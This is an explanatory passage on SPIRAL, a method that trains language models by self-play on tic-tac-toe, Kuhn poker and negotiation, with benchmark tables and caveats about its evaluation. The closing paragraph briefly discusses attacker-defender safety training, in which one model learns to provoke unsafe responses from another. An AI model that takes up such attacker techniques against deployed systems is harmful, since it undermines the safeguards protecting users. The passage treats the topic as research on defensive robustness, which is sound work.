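A language model can also get a curriculum from an opponent. An earlier project, *SPIRAL* (Liu, Yu and colleagues, 2025), trained models by self-play on three zero-sum games: tic-tac-toe, Kuhn poker (played with three cards), and a simple negotiation over resources. One model plays both sides, writing out its reasoning before each move. At the end of the game, the winner receives a reward of 1 and the loser −1.

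One side may have an advantage, so the method keeps a running average of the results for each role in each game and subtracts it from the reward. For example, if the first player in tic-tac-toe averages 0.3 and the second −0.3, a draw counts as −0.3 for the first player and 0.3 for the second. Without this correction, the models gradually stopped writing out their reasoning, and their scores on general reasoning tests fell.

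After training the models, the researchers tested them on eight benchmarks in mathematics, science and general knowledge. For comparison, they trained the same models to imitate 25,000 games played by a larger model. The table gives average scores.

| Model | Before | After imitation | After self-play |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B-Base | 34.0 | 39.7 | 44.5 |
| Qwen3-8B-Base | 39.5 | 46.1 | 49.6 |
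| Octothinker-8B-Base | 25.8 | 27.0 | 33.8 |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 23.9 | 25.0 | 25.9 |
| DeepSeek-Distill-Qwen-7B | 60.4 | 58.3 | 61.8 |

The first three are base models, which are trained to continue text but have little or no training in following instructions. They gained 8 to 10.5 points, while the other two gained 2 points or less. This suggests that self-play partly taught the base models habits that other models already had, such as following the rules of a task and working through it in steps.

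Results on unseen games support this explanation. Against a fixed opponent, Gemini 2.0 Flash, the 4-billion-parameter base model won 0.2% of games of Pig Dice. After training on tic-tac-toe alone, it won 97.6%, the same as an instruction-tuned model. Tic-tac-toe strategy is unlikely to explain such a large improvement in a dice game. Over six games, the model trained on all three training games won 59.5% on average, but the instruction-tuned model won 57.6% without any self-play.

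Better habits probably don't explain all of the improvement. Models that trained against a fixed Mistral or Gemini opponent could have picked up the same habits, but their benchmark scores improved less. Liu and colleagues attribute the difference to the self-play opponent's continued improvement. They also report that the self-play model's win rate against its version from 16 steps earlier stayed between 50% and 52%. That doesn't demonstrate progress by itself, since a model that had stopped learning would also win about half its games against a recent copy.

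SPADE has the same two lead authors as SPIRAL and reuses its idea of correcting rewards separately for each role, so SPADE's results aren't an independent replication. The later paper also criticises SPIRAL, arguing that such methods can stop improving once they reach the limits of what the model can already generate.

SPIRAL's benchmarks measure transfer from games to other kinds of problem. Its matches against Gemini test the models on an unfamiliar opponent, but that opponent doesn't adapt. In the fixed-opponent comparison, models were trained to beat Mistral Small 3 and Gemini 2.0 Flash-Lite, the only frozen models tested in this way. The model that trained against Gemini won no games early in training and 62.5% after 384 steps. The main experiments don't train a new adversary against the finished self-play model.

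In attacker-defender safety training, one model learns to provoke unsafe responses and another learns to respond safely. The central question is whether the defender can resist an attacker that adapts to it. Kuhn poker would be a good place to start measuring how well a model trained with SPIRAL resists an adapting opponent. A round has only a few decision points, so researchers could estimate how often the trained model chooses each action and calculate its exploitability directly.
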